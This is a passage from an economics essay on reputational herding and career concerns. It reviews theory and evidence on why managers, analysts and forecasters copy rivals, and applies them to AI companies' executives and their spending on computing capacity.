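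Copying of this sort is often good for the company too. If a boom has a 60% chance and would earn the company 100, investing loses money on average only if a bust would cost more than 150, so the owners would also want to invest if a bust cost 120. If it cost 160, the manager would still invest against the owners' interests, because the manager's reputation depends on being right about whether a boom comes, not on how much money is at stake.

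Scharfstein and Stein (2000) published a two-page reply in the same issue of the *American Economic Review*. Ottaviani and Sørensen's comment narrows their claim but leaves the mechanism in place. It accepts that managers have a stronger incentive to herd when their signals tend to match. With a 60% chance of a boom, dissent lowers the follower's reputation from 0.50 to 0.42 if signals are independent, and to 0.29 if smart managers always receive the same signal.

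In other cases, managers herd only if they can share the blame. If each company's project succeeds or fails for its own reasons, a rival's investment is no evidence about the other companies' prospects, so their managers would have reason to copy it only if smart managers' signals tended to agree. Ottaviani and Sørensen doubt that such signals would agree when the projects are unrelated. For AI, this suggests more herding over total computing capacity, where every company is betting on much the same demand, than over an unusual chip or model design.

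Another exception arises when managers sometimes receive conclusive evidence. If their signals are independent, one of them will eventually have proof that the crowd is wrong and act on it. But sharing the blame can keep managers following the crowd even in this case, particularly if the leader has a good reputation or smart managers are only slightly better informed than dumb ones.

The comment also makes the theory harder to test. When good-or-bad signals are independent and the gain is as large as the loss, reputational herding and an information cascade produce the same behaviour from different motives. The behaviour differs when gains and losses are unequal, and reputational concerns do not always lead to the worse result. Suppose the odds of a boom are even, and investing gains 120 in a boom and loses 100 otherwise. After the leader invests, an owner with a bad signal would still invest,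 expecting to gain 10, and later observers would learn nothing from the decision. A manager who cares only about reputation, and whose signal is independent, is indifferent and may follow the bad signal, which gives others useful information.

Executives choose how much to build, not just whether to build, but even the exact amount may not reveal how confident they are. *Professional advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies experts whose signals vary continuously in strength and who may report whatever they like, and shows that their reports can convey at most two distinct messages. An expert can convey the direction of the evidence but not its strength, because anyone believed to be reporting the strength honestly would gain by shading the report towards the signal a good forecaster would most likely have received. If opinion already leans heavily one way, the expert conveys nothing.

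When experts report in sequence, each learns from the earlier reports, but after a finite number of experts the reports stop being informative and opinion settles without reaching certainty. These reports cost the expert nothing, though, while an extra $10 billion of capital spending is expensive for the company. So shareholders can probably learn more from a spending figure than from a forecast, at least when the executive has some of their own money in the firm.

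### Managers who know how good they are

A follower who doesn't know whether he or she is smart has good reason to copy a rival, but many executives have some idea of their ability. Avery and Chevalier (1999), in *Herding over the career*, found that managers with no such private knowledge herd, while managers with enough of it anti-herd, choosing differently from the rival even when that is inefficient.

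The turning point is easy to calculate when smart managers always see the same signal. Suppose the market thinks half of managers are smart, but a particular follower privately puts his or her own chance at X. If this follower disagrees with the leader, and the market understands that only confident followers disagree, the follower's reputation becomes

X × 0.5 / (1 − 0.5 × X)

At X = 0.5 this gives the familiar 0.33. At X = 2/3 it gives 0.50, the same as the follower would get by copying, and at 0.8 it gives 0.67. So followers stop herding once the more confident among them rate themselves at two thirds or better. Ottaviani and Sørensen made the same calculation for independent signals, and with signals as accurate as those in the example, the threshold falls to 0.55. Followers whose confidence lies between 0.55 and 0.67 therefore herd only because they can share the blame.

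Managers who know their ability perfectly behave differently again. Trueman (1994), in *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior*, modelled stock analysts, who tend to release forecasts close to those already published, even when their own information doesn't justify it. Ottaviani and Sørensen use this case to show how smart managers separate themselves from the rest. Smart managers follow their signals because they know the signals are good, while dumb managers, who know theirs are worthless, try to pass for smart.

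In the running example, with independent signals, a boom is 65% likely after the leader invests. A dumb follower therefore does best for the company by always copying, for an expected gain of 23. But if all dumb followers copied, only smart ones would dissent. Dissent would then prove ability, and dumb followers would want to dissent too. In equilibrium, about 78% of dumb followers with a bad signal refuse to invest. Dumb followers as a whole then refuse about 39% of the time, which costs their companies about 9 each on average. This anti-herding wastes the leader's information, just as herding wastes the follower's.

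Dassiou (1999), in *The impact of signal dependence and own ability awareness on herding behaviour*, considered the case where managers know their own ability perfectly and smart managers' signals always agree. In that case, a smart manager who moves second reports truthfully, and a dumb one may herd.

Competition for a single position has a similar effect. Suppose only one of the two managers can get a job, and it goes to whoever the market thinks abler. If the market expects managers to act on their own signals, a follower who copies an investing leader ends with the same reputation as the leader and has an even chance of getting the job. A follower with a bad signal who refuses to copy also has an even chance, because the follower is equally likely to end at 0.53 against the leader's 0.13 or the reverse. The follower therefore has no reason to copy, and any extra reward for being seen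 as uniquely able would lead the follower to dissent. The market for heads of AI laboratories may be closer to this than to the original model, in which both managers can be thought smart without hurting each other's prospects.

The urge to look independent can also spoil the advice a decision-maker receives. In *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, careerist decision-makers contradict other people's recommendations too often, and some avoid consulting advisers even when the advice is free. The advisers expect to be contradicted, so they slant their recommendations, even if they care only about the outcome. A laboratory chief known for overruling the finance department might therefore get worse forecasts from it.

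By Avery and Chevalier's reasoning, AI executives who are new to the business have the most to gain from matching rivals, because they have little private evidence of their own judgement. Executives who have spent ten years watching their own technical bets succeed or fail have better grounds for breaking away. Theorists disagree about the separate effect of public reputation.

Yan (2025), in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, models highly regarded decision-makers as less likely to herd, because they trust their own signals more and a bad outcome does them less harm. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, even a highly regarded follower can do better by copying. A follower rated 0.80 who contradicts a leader rated 0.50 drops to 0.67 on average. In both models, herding grows when experts' information is highly correlated. Information cascade models don't predict this, which gives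 researchers one way to distinguish reputational herding from cascades.

### When the first mover holds back

In both versions of the theory, the follower copies the leader, even when the leader decides not to build. Moreno de Barreda shows that if the leader stays out, a follower with a good signal stays out too, because investing alone and losing would hurt the follower's reputation as much as refusing alone and missing a boom. With a gain of 120 and a loss of 100, the company misses an average gain of 10 each time this happens. Reputational herding therefore makes executives act alike, but whether it speeds up building depends on what the first one decided.

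When an industry expects a boom, it can take fewer managers to start a herd of investment than a herd of caution. Suppose a boom starts out 60% likely and signals are independent. If the leader invests, every later manager invests regardless of their own signal. If the leader refuses, a follower with a good signal still puts the chance of a boom at 60% and invests. After two refusals the chance is about 30%, and a good signal raises it only to 45%, so the third manager stays out whatever their signal.

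The leader's reputation also matters. If smart managers always agree, a follower rated 0.50 who contradicts a leader rated 0.80 falls to 0.17 on average, because the market assumes that the leader was the smart one. A follower who contradicts a leader rated 0.20 falls only to 0.44. By this reasoning, an admired laboratory that publicly slowed its building would let other executives slow theirs with less risk to their reputations, provided their directors believed it had slowed out of judgement and not for lack of money.

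## Where reputational herding has been measured

Economists have tested the theory mostly on people who forecast or invest for a living, such as stock analysts, fund managers, newsletter writers and economic forecasters. Researchers can compare these people's choices with a visible average and often follow their careers, so they can test whether employers punish people for deviating from the average as well as for being wrong, and whether those with the most to fear stay closest to it.

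### Fund managers and stock analysts

Chevalier and Ellison, in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (1999), followed 453 people who each ran a US share fund alone at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. They counted a manager as dismissed if, a year later, the manager had lost the fund and was running less money elsewhere or none at all. Dismissals occurred in 15.5% of cases a year. A manager of average age, about 44, who trailed the market by ten percentage points was about 7 points more likely to be dismissed, and one ten years younger was 14 points more likely.

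They then compared managers with equal returns to see whether an unusual portfolio in itself made dismissal more likely. The table gives the change in a manager's yearly chance of dismissal, in percentage points, when the portfolio was one standard deviation further than average from the norm for similar funds. Fund-specific risk is the part of a fund's ups and downs that doesn't come from the market as a whole.

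| Manager and type of departure from the norm | Fund trailed the market | Fund beat the market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 35, unusual mix of industries | +4.5 | +2.0 |
| Aged 45, unusual mix of industries | +2.7 | +0.4 |
| Aged 35, unusual level of fund-specific risk | +5.5 | +1.0 |
| Aged 45, unusual level of fund-specific risk | +2.0 | −2.2 |

Only 4.5, 2.7 and 5.5 are too far from zero to be easily explained by chance. The younger managers show the pattern the herding model predicts. In the earlier example, a manager's reputation ends 0.33 lower after failing alone than after failing with others, but only 0.12 lower after succeeding alone than after succeeding with others.

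Young managers also behaved as if they knew this. Those ten years younger than average kept their mix of industries about 11% closer to the norm, and the results were similar for two measures of risk. But age, fund size, fund type and the year together explained only about a tenth of the differences between managers, so career stage had little influence on how they invested.

Some of this closeness may be ordinary caution. Among managers under 45, each point of return below the market raised the chance of dismissal by about 1.7 points, while each point above it lowered the chance by only 0.3. That asymmetry gives managers reason to avoid risks even if they can't see anyone else's portfolio. Chevalier and Ellison also had no data on bonuses and could not always tell a dismissal from a voluntary move.

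A more awkward problem is that fund companies sell a style of investing. Customers who bought a "growth" fund may object when the manager invests differently, so a company can have reason to replace an unconventional manager without thinking less of the manager's ability. The press criticised Jeff Vinik, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund, for his large holding of technology stocks in 1995, though he beat 80% of growth funds that year. It also criticised his later move into cash and bonds, and he left the fund in 1996.

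Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, studied stock analysts, who publish forecasts of companies' earnings. They found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts, and also over bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus, even when those were no less accurate. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, were less likely to publish early and revised more often. An analyst who waits and then revises acts much like the follower in the herding model, who protects their reputation by moving second.

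An inexperienced analyst might also copy older colleagues because those colleagues know more. Such an information cascade could explain the caution, but not why employers punish boldness among equally accurate analysts. The employers' behaviour is therefore stronger evidence of a reputational motive than the analysts' caution, though inexperienced analysts who make bold forecasts may differ in other ways visible to employers but not to researchers.

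Later work on analysts broadly agrees about experience. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that bold forecasts become more likely with experience, past accuracy and the size of the analyst's firm. Jegadeesh and Kim, in *Do Analysts Herd*, found instead that analysts at larger firms herded more. They studied recommendations to buy or sell rather than earnings forecasts, and inferred herding from share prices, which moved more when an analyst's new recommendation departed from the consensus than when it came closer. Investors apparently expect analysts to herd, and so give less weight to recommendations that move towards the consensus.

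Changing employers has a similar effect to inexperience. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) reports strong herding in analysts' earnings forecasts after they move to a new firm, with no significant overall effect on accuracy. A new employer knows less about the analyst, which would strengthen the career motive to herd, but the paper suggests the cause may be unfamiliar surroundings.

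Employers reward some departures from the consensus more than others. Hong and Kubik found in *Analyzing the Analysts* that accurate analysts were more likely to move to prestigious firms, but that among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus were also more likely to do so. Accuracy mattered less and optimism mattered more during the stock-market mania of the late 1990s, so doubting the boom was riskier for an analyst's career than exaggerating it.

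### Forecasters who own the firm

Economic forecasters give a less tidy answer about age. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, assumed that a forecaster's reward depends on two distances:

reward = R(distance from the actual result, distance from the other forecasters' average)

A larger error lowers a forecaster's reward. Distance from the average forecast might raise it, lower it or make no difference. If it makes no difference, forecasters do best to publish what they really expect. Lamont reasoned that if reputation matters, its influence should change over a career, so forecasters should move towards or away from the average as they become established.

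He tested this on the forecasts that *Business Week* published at the end of each year. According to *The Numbers Game* (University of Chicago Magazine, 1996), the work in progress covered 118 economists and 15 statistical models from 1971 to 1992. With every ten years of experience, economists' forecasts of growth in national output moved another 0.22 percentage points from the consensus, when the growth figure was often only 2% or 3%. The bolder forecasts were also less accurate.

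Most of the effect came from 11 people who had founded consulting firms named after themselves. Forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little. Lamont's explanation was that owners want publicity and radical forecasts attract it.

Results from other surveys contradict the effect of age. Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic forecasts and microeconomic forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, got different results from a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia survey and argued that the two surveys' different methods could explain the discrepancy. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, used the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel of named economists from 1982 to 2002. After ten years on the panel, a forecaster's interest rate forecasts were about 0.04 percentage points closer to the average. They also cite Pons-Novell, who found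 no effect of age in a third survey.

The effect of ownership was more robust. Economists on the *Wall Street Journal* panel whose firms carried their names made interest-rate forecasts 0.13 to 0.22 points further from the average than other panelists did, a gap several times the effect of ten years' experience. Their boldness probably didn't reflect better information, since none of the 33 panelists with at least 20 forecasts significantly outperformed a forecast of no change in interest rates and the dollar-yen exchange rate.

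### Why young people herd in some studies and not in others

Whether young managers herd seems to depend partly on what they know about their own ability. Chevalier and Ellison think that young fund managers learn how able they are at the same time as their employers do. Avery and Chevalier's reasoning implies that such managers would conform until they had some private evidence of their ability. Prendergast and Stole's model, in which young managers are bolder, assumes that they already know how good their information is.

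Li, Low and Makhija's finding that younger chief executives expand more boldly fits the second assumption if people who reach the top early have already seen good evidence of their own ability. A 35-year-old fund manager and a 45-year-old chief executive may both be young for the job, but the chief executive has won a long series of promotions. Age is therefore a poor proxy for the evidence managers have of their own ability, which is what matters in the theory.

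Some evidence suggests that able people herd less. Jiang and Verardo (2018), in *Does Herding Behavior Reveal Skill*, measured how closely mutual funds followed the trades of other large investors. The followers earned over 2% a year less than the funds that traded against the crowd, and the gap was wider among managers with stronger career concerns. Jiang and Verardo attribute the gap to skill, because the independent funds also chose better among stocks that large investors seldom traded. Copying could thus reflect weak ability as well as the fear of looking weak.

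Greenwood and Nagel found that young fund managers invested heavily in technology stocks during the dot-com bubble. Their holdings were bold if judged by distance from the average, but the stocks were also the most fashionable. An AI executive who outspends every rival during a boom is similarly hard to interpret, since the spending may show independence or an unusually strong attachment to the common view.

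Most of these comparisons are also between different people. The older ones have kept their jobs, while some of their bold contemporaries will have lost theirs and left the data. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by following the same person before and after a change in reputation.

### Award winners and runners-up

*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* takes this approach with stock analysts. Yan compared analysts who won a professional award with runners-up, before and after the award. Winners and runners-up should have similar skill, but the award suddenly raises only the winners' reputations.

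The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts one group's change from the other's. Suppose, with invented figures, that winners stay close to the consensus in 60% of their forecasts before the award and 50% after it, while runners-up go from 60% to 57%. The 3-point fall among runners-up presumably came from something that affected everyone, perhaps a year of surprising company results. Winners would have fallen by about as much without the award, so the award accounts for the other 7 points. This assumes the two groups would have followed the same path if nobody had won. Researchers can't observe that, but they can make it plausible by checking whether the groups moved together in earlier years.

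Winners herded less once their reputations had risen, as Yan's model predicts. In *Consequences of Winning*, an earlier version of the work, Yan attributed herding to the fear of being "uniquely wrong", which leads people to copy others even when they know it makes them less likely to be right.

The award may change more than an analyst's reputation, though. *How does reputational capital affect professional behavior* found that analysts who had just entered *Institutional Investor* magazine's all-star rankings became bolder, more optimistic and less accurate. They also forecast more often and covered more companies. In the herding model's running example, a follower who stops copying is right just as often as before, so the loss of accuracy needs another explanation. The new stars may have had too much to do, or may have been using their new influence to move prices.

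*Do Professional Rankings Affect Analyst Behavior* supports the finding on optimism with a closer comparison, between analysts who came third and made the all-star list and those who came next and missed it. If winners mainly become more optimistic, they will move away from the consensus without necessarily being freer to express doubts.

The evidence on newsletter writers points the other way. *Herding among Investment Newsletters* (Graham 1999) examined whether they followed the recommendations of Value Line, a well-known investment research service. Writers were more likely to do so if they had a high reputation or low ability, or if the writers' private information tended to agree. A writer with a high reputation has more to protect. However, Graham's evidence compares different writers, so it does less than Yan's to rule out the possibility that well-regarded writers differed in some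 other way.

The two findings on reputation may conflict less than they seem to, because Graham treated reputation and ability separately, whereas an award can raise both the market's opinion of an analyst and the analyst's own. In the earlier example, a follower rated 0.50 gained by dissenting only if their private estimate was above 0.67. If the market's rating rises to 0.70, copying preserves that higher rating, so the follower gains by dissenting only if their private estimate exceeds 0.82.

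In that example, people herd more when their public reputation exceeds their own estimate of their ability, and less when they are privately confident. Graham's highly regarded writers of low ability would copy. Yan's winners would copy less if the award raised their confidence more than their public standing, or if it made outsiders more forgiving of failure. Nobody has measured the two effects separately, so this explanation is a guess.

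Other evidence on analysts tends to support Yan. UNSW BusinessThink's *How reputation affects the quality of analysts' earnings forecasts* describes research in which more reputable analysts did not simply repeat companies' earnings guidance. This shows independence from the companies, but not necessarily from other analysts. Graham and Yan agree in linking correlated information with more herding.

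### From forecasts to data centres

Researchers can check thousands of comparable analysts' forecasts against actual earnings within months, but a data-centre programme is a single bet whose result takes years to appear. Suppose the yearly chance of dismissal were 15.5% for executives who matched the crowd and 20% for those who didn't, about the gap Chevalier and Ellison found for 35-year-old fund managers with unusual portfolios that failed. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 1,100 executive-years in each group, which ten chief executives would take more than two centuries to accumulate.

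The shortage of results may also strengthen the motive. In Holmström's formula, with both precisions equal to 1, a new result moves the market's estimate of ability 1/42 of the way towards it after 40 earlier results, but a quarter of the way after two. If a large building programme is nearly as informative as an earnings forecast, each programme matters far more to its executive's reputation than each forecast does to its forecaster's. But luck plays such a large part in these programmes that the comparison may overstate how informative they are.

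Reputational herding is also easier to identify among forecasters than among AI companies. One analyst's forecast hardly changes a company's earnings, so analysts have little commercial reason to match a rival's forecast. Among AI companies, strategic complementarity could produce similar decisions without any concern for reputation.

Some predictions survive these differences:

- Among hired executives whose companies fall behind, those who chose an unusual strategy should lose their jobs more often than those who made the same mistake as everyone else.
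- Hired executives with few past decisions that have proved right or wrong should match rivals' spending more closely, particularly just after joining a new company. The number of past bets should matter more than age.
- Less proven executives should announce their plans later and revise them more often.
- Founders who control their companies should stand further from the average, in either direction, and make more striking public forecasts. The forecasters with eponymous firms suggest that some of this is publicity.
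- Imitation should be closest where companies rely on the same evidence, as with total computing capacity.
- While a boom lasts, an executive who overestimates demand should suffer less than one who underestimates it by the same amount.

The evidence does not settle how a great success, such as a widely admired model, would affect an executive's independence. Yan's results imply that it would make the executive more willing to differ from rivals, and Graham's imply the reverse. Success may also make it easier to leave. Yan traced the careers of about 3,000 analysts and found that award winners were 30% to 40% more likely than others to start their own businesses. An executive who could do the same has less to fear from the present board but still needs a good reputation with investors.

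## What falling behind costs an AI executive

Career concerns and reputational herding both require that someone thinks less of an executive who lags, and that this lower opinion harms the executive. For a chief executive, the most obvious harm is dismissal, which economists have studied in large samples of companies since the 1980s.

### How boards decide

In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, a board sees a result and updates its estimate of the chief executive's ability, much as the market does in Holmström's model. The board dismisses the executive if the estimate falls below the expected ability of a replacement by more than the cost of making the change.

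Suppose ability among candidates has a standard deviation of 1, and replacing an executive does as much harm as a 0.5 drop in ability. If luck varies as much as ability, the board moves its estimate of the executive's ability halfway from the average towards the result, so it dismisses anyone whose result is more than 1 below average. That happens 24% of the time. The figure falls to 16% if luck has three times the variance of ability, and rises to 28% if it has a third of the variance. Executives are therefore more likely to be dismissed over results that are more informative about their ability, which in AI means releases more than data centres.

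Real boards dismiss far fewer people than this. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, counted 875 forced departures among 3,365 changes of chief executive at 3,042 firms between 1993 and 2009. That would be 1.7% a year if every firm had been in the sample for all 17 years. Many were not, so the true rate is somewhat higher, but it is still far below the rate among Chevalier and Ellison's fund managers.

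Official dismissals understate how often executives lose their jobs over poor performance, because boards often let an unsuccessful executive "retire". In *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover*, Jenter and Lewellen (2020) estimated how often chief executives leave when their companies do very well, and attributed any departures above that rate to worse performance. By this measure, performance causes close to half of all departures, including 41% of those that earlier studies called voluntary. Those studies classed 20% of departures as forced. In *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025*, exechange scored each departure by how much it looked like a dismissal, and judged about three in ten departures between 2017 and 2025 to be forced.

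Jenter and Lewellen also found that boards rely much more on recent results than on older ones, and ignore the distant past. This fits the version of Holmström's model in which talent changes over time, but not a model in which ability is fixed. Boards' focus on recent results can discourage executives from building data centres, which cost money for years before they earn any.

None of this proves that boards dismiss executives because they have lowered their estimate of the executives' ability. A board might also dismiss an executive after bad results only to keep the next one working hard. Hermalin and Weisbach doubt that anyone can separate the two explanations with the available data, even by looking at how share prices respond to a dismissal.

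### Bad years for everyone

In standard theory, a board should ignore anything its chief executive couldn't control, such as an industry-wide slump. Jenter and Kanaan found that boards only partly do so. When an industry's share returns fall from the top tenth to the bottom tenth, the probability that a board forces out its chief executive doubles. A 2% yearly risk, for example, would become 4%.

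Jenter and Kanaan's result weakens the idea that managers can share the blame for a common error. If many companies build too many data centres and their shares fall together, the result implies that more of their chief executives will lose their jobs, even though they all made the same mistake.

The more detailed results fit the herding story even less well. An industry slump raises the risk of dismissal only slightly for executives who are beating their rivals, but a lot for those who are trailing them. So an executive who stayed out of the overbuilding would be fairly safe when the glut came. One who held back and missed a boom would trail rivals in a good year, when boards dismiss far fewer laggards than in a bad one. In the herding example, though, being the only one to miss a boom was the worst possible outcome.

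The comparison is indirect because Jenter and Kanaan measured share returns and did not record whether executives had copied anyone. They suggest that a board may learn less about an executive's shortcomings when the company lags in good times than in bad times. But if an executive publicly declined to build while every rival built, the board has a much clearer explanation for the lag than usual.

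They offer other explanations for the industry effect. Downturns may test skills that nobody could observe before, or require different ones, and boards may blame executives for bad luck. Or a few large firms may affect one another's results, in which case it makes sense to punish an executive for the whole group's performance. That last explanation could apply to AI, where companies that all overbuild would lower the price each could charge for computing.

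Other economists doubt that the effect exists. Fee, Hadlock and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Models of CEO Turnover*, called the evidence for it "weak and fragile". Their data, described in *Luck and CEO Turnover* (2015), covered almost all changes of chief executive at listed US firms from 1990 onwards. They varied the method to see which results held. Poor performance relative to the industry predicted departures every time. The industry's own performance mattered only under a particular combination of methodological choices, which included relying on press reports to decide who had been forced out.

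Journalists may be more likely to call a departure forced when the company has done badly, whether or not the board forced it. The usual method of classifying departures also depends heavily on age. In an earlier draft, Fee and colleagues pointed out that it treats a 59-year-old who leaves as almost surely dismissed and a 60-year-old as almost surely not. However, several other teams have found an industry effect, so the evidence for it does not rest on a single paper.

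If Fee and colleagues are right, boards compare executives only with their rivals. No executive would then be fired for an error that every company made, and copying rivals would protect an executive's job almost completely. If Jenter and Kanaan are right, copying rivals gives only partial protection. Both agree that executives who trail their rivals risk losing their jobs.

*Product Market Peers and Relative Performance Evaluation* reports that boards on average only partly remove shared shocks from their judgements, but remove them completely when a firm has many competitors selling similar products. A board can remove whatever hit every firm by subtracting the rivals' average result, but that average also contains the rivals' own talent and luck. This added noise shrinks as the number of rivals grows, which may partly explain the finding. If talent and luck each have a variance of 1, subtracting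 the average of four rivals adds 0.5 to the variance of the comparison, while subtracting the average of forty adds only 0.05.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the technology industry's huge capital expenditure comes from fewer than half a dozen of the 510 large US companies in its sample. A board at one of those companies has too few rivals to judge its chief executive against reliably, so the chief executive probably can't count on the board to fully excuse a mistake that rivals also made.

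### Who can dismiss whom

Research on executive dismissals mostly concerns companies whose boards are free to fire their leaders. Boards differ a good deal in how free they are to fire the executives who decide on AI spending and releases.

| Leader | Who can remove the leader |
| --- | --- |
| Chief executives of Microsoft, Amazon and Apple | Directors, whom ordinary shareholders elect |
| Chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent | Directors, in whose election two founders hold most of the votes |
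| Mark Zuckerberg at Meta | In practice, nobody |
| Head of OpenAI | Directors of a company not yet on the stock market |
| Head of Anthropic | Directors, most of whom the trustees elect, though the co-founders hold great power |
| Heads of AI divisions | The chief executive above them |

Microsoft, Amazon and Apple give each share one vote, and no shareholder comes near a majority, so their chief executives are hired managers without voting control. Investors can also put pressure on them without a vote. Jenter and Lewellen found that chief executives' performance-related departures were more common around activist shareholder campaigns and large sales by institutions.

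Sundar Pichai is also a hired executive, but Alphabet's two founders hold most of its shareholder votes. Alphabet's (2026) proxy statement, the document that a listed company sends shareholders before their annual vote, put Larry Page's share of the votes at 27.4% and Sergey Brin's at 25.3% in early April. Pichai had less than 1%. Because the founders together hold 52.7%, other investors cannot force Pichai out if both oppose it, and neither founder has enough votes to do it alone. His reputation with Page and Brin therefore counts for more than his reputation with fund managers. If they admire boldness in AI, he has reason to be bold even when other investors are nervous.

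A laboratory's board may have less power in practice than it has in law. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them, and took him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. This showed how much a laboratory's chief depends on the opinion of researchers, who can easily find work at a rival. The dispute was not about falling behind, but researchers may want to work for whoever is ahead. Altman's position will change again if OpenAI goes ahead with its listing.

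People who run AI inside a larger company are probably the most exposed, because replacing them takes no shareholder vote and little public explanation. In Hermalin and Weisbach's calculation, cutting the cost of a replacement from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the chance of dismissal from 24% to 44%. These executives seldom approve a data-centre budget themselves, but they request computing power and have a large say in when a model is ready. If fear of dismissal speeds up AI development at all, it could well do so at this level.

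### The founder who keeps his job

Fear of losing his job cannot explain Zuckerberg's spending at Meta, which is among the highest of any company. Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that he held 60.8% of the votes in April, and he still had a majority in October. Meta is a "controlled company" under stock-exchange rules, so it doesn't need a majority of independent directors, though it has chosen to have one. Managers in Holmström's model work to build a reputation that will raise their future pay, but Zuckerberg, at his own request, receives a $1 salary and no bonus or share awards.

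Shareholders have objected without effect. According to *Meta AGM Results*, a 2026 proposal on Meta's two classes of shares won 26.5% of the vote. If Zuckerberg voted his shares against it, at least two-thirds of the other votes cast were in favour.

Founders may also care about reputation, since they need recruits and investors. This applies to some extent at Meta, which pays its staff largely in shares. At the end of 2025 it had promised about 115 million shares to employees below the top executives. At roughly $625 each, the price implied by the directors' grants that year, those shares were worth about $72 billion, and a 20% fall in the price would have cut the pay staff were expecting by about $14 billion. Zuckerberg therefore has good reason to care what investors and researchers think of Meta's position in AI.

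Meta's other shareholders gain along with Zuckerberg when the company keeps its researchers, so spending to keep them is ordinary competition. The theory of career concerns would apply only if Zuckerberg spent more than is good for Meta in order to be seen as a leader who did not miss AI.

Mark Zuckerberg could overspend on AI to protect his reputation, and Meta's board could not stop him because he holds most of the votes. He owns only about 13% of the shares, so if Meta wasted $10 billion on a data centre, he would bear about $1.3 billion of the loss and other shareholders would bear the rest. Nothing in the public record shows that he spends for this reason, though, and a founder who sincerely expected AI to transform his business would spend the same way. Hired executives have spent on a similar scale, but Zuckerberg has no reason to fear his board, so his case makes it harder to treat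 their spending as a sign of fear.

Jenter and Lewellen found that chief executives who founded their companies often leave after poor performance. This result probably applies less well to Zuckerberg than to other founders, because he holds a majority of the votes and the directors can't outvote him.

### Apple, which did not match its rivals

Apple is the best available test of the consequences of restraint, because it is as large as the companies that spend most on AI and has spent far less. Its capital expenditure was $12.72 billion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple's AI spending trails far behind other megacaps. It's not hurting sales* (2025). Yu and colleagues had a language model grade the AI passages in companies' annual filings from 1 to 5. Since 2023, every "Magnificent Seven" technology company except Apple has received a 5. The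 grades depend on how companies describe themselves, but Yu and colleagues also note a widespread view that Apple lags behind its peers.

Apple delayed an improved version of its Siri assistant in March 2025. In December it announced that John Giannandrea, who led its work on AI, would step down and retire the following spring. It hired Amar Subramanya, who had spent most of his career at Google, as vice-president for AI. Jenter and Lewellen's work gives reason to distrust the label "retirement" in general, and the timing of Giannandrea's departure suggests that the Siri delay played a part.

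Tim Cook's departure as chief executive looks different. He handed over to John Ternus on 1 September 2026 and became executive chairman. Apple (2026) said that the board had unanimously approved the change after "a thoughtful, long-term succession planning process". Companies often describe successions this way, but Bloomberg's *Apple’s CEO to Hand Reins to Deputy After Record-Setting Run* (2026) noted that its reporters had already identified Ternus as the heir apparent. Cook had been chief executive for 15 years, and Apple was worth about $4 trillion.

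There is no good evidence that AI prompted the handover, and the details make it less likely. A board that had lost confidence in Cook would hardly have made him its chairman, and a board worried mainly about AI would be unlikely to choose a hardware engineer who had been at Apple for 25 years. Herrera (2026) asked in *Apple's new era* whether the company needed an outsider who would move faster in AI and make bigger bets, but the directors evidently thought it did not.

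Investors have been uneasy about Apple's AI, but this has not hurt its share price much. Fortune put the company's value at $4.6 trillion at the end of August and $4.9 trillion at the start of November. When Ternus gave his first quarterly results on 2 November, the shares fell in after-hours trading even though earnings had beaten expectations. Herrera (2026), in *Apple’s new CEO sees early wins, but the honeymoon is over*, attributed the fall to the outlook for profit margins and to slowing growth in services. Apple expected a gross margin of 45% to 46% in the next quarter, down from 47.9%, mainly because memory chips had become expensive.

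AI was a secondary complaint. Investors did not seem convinced that Apple had a winning AI strategy, and Siri still trailed the leading chatbots. Gene Munster, an Apple investor, wrote that personal AI agents were the biggest threat to its business. On the call, Ternus described Siri as "primarily request-based today" and gave few details about what would come next.

Apple's case is limited evidence about other companies. Apple earns most of its money from devices and can license AI models from others, so it loses less by not building than a company that rents out computing power does. If Microsoft or Google had held back, customers would have taken their business to a rival's data centres. Cook also had an exceptionally long record of success. His case shows that a respected chief executive of a very profitable company could decline to match his rivals and keep his board's confidence.

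By Avery and Chevalier's reasoning, Ternus should be more inclined than Cook to copy rivals, because he has no record as a chief executive. Hermalin and Weisbach also point out that boards gain more from watching a new chief closely than an established one. But Jean-Louis Gassée, a former Apple executive, told Fortune he doubted that Ternus was "intent on rushing to make a name for himself". A sharp rise in Apple's capital spending over the next two years would be only weak evidence for the reputational theory, because the new Siri needs more computing power anyway.

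### What executives say they fear

In IBM's 2025 survey of 2,000 chief executives in more than 30 countries, 64% acknowledged investing in some technologies before they clearly understood the value, because of the risk of falling behind. Boston Consulting Group's January 2026 survey of nearly 2,400 executives included about 640 chief executives, around half of whom said their job security depended on getting AI right.

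The executives IBM surveyed came close to admitting that their companies invest without good evidence. But the question concerned technologies in general, and an executive who invested early for fear of losing customers, rather than for fear of damage to their own reputation, would also have agreed with the statement. Boston Consulting Group did ask about the executive's own job, as the theory requires, but its wording covers more than falling behind. An executive who wastes a fortune on AI has also failed to get it right, so fear of losing the job could make someone cautious.

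Both sponsors sell AI services, and a finding that executives dread being late helps to sell them. This commercial interest may have influenced which questions the sponsors asked and which results they put first, but it doesn't make the answers false.

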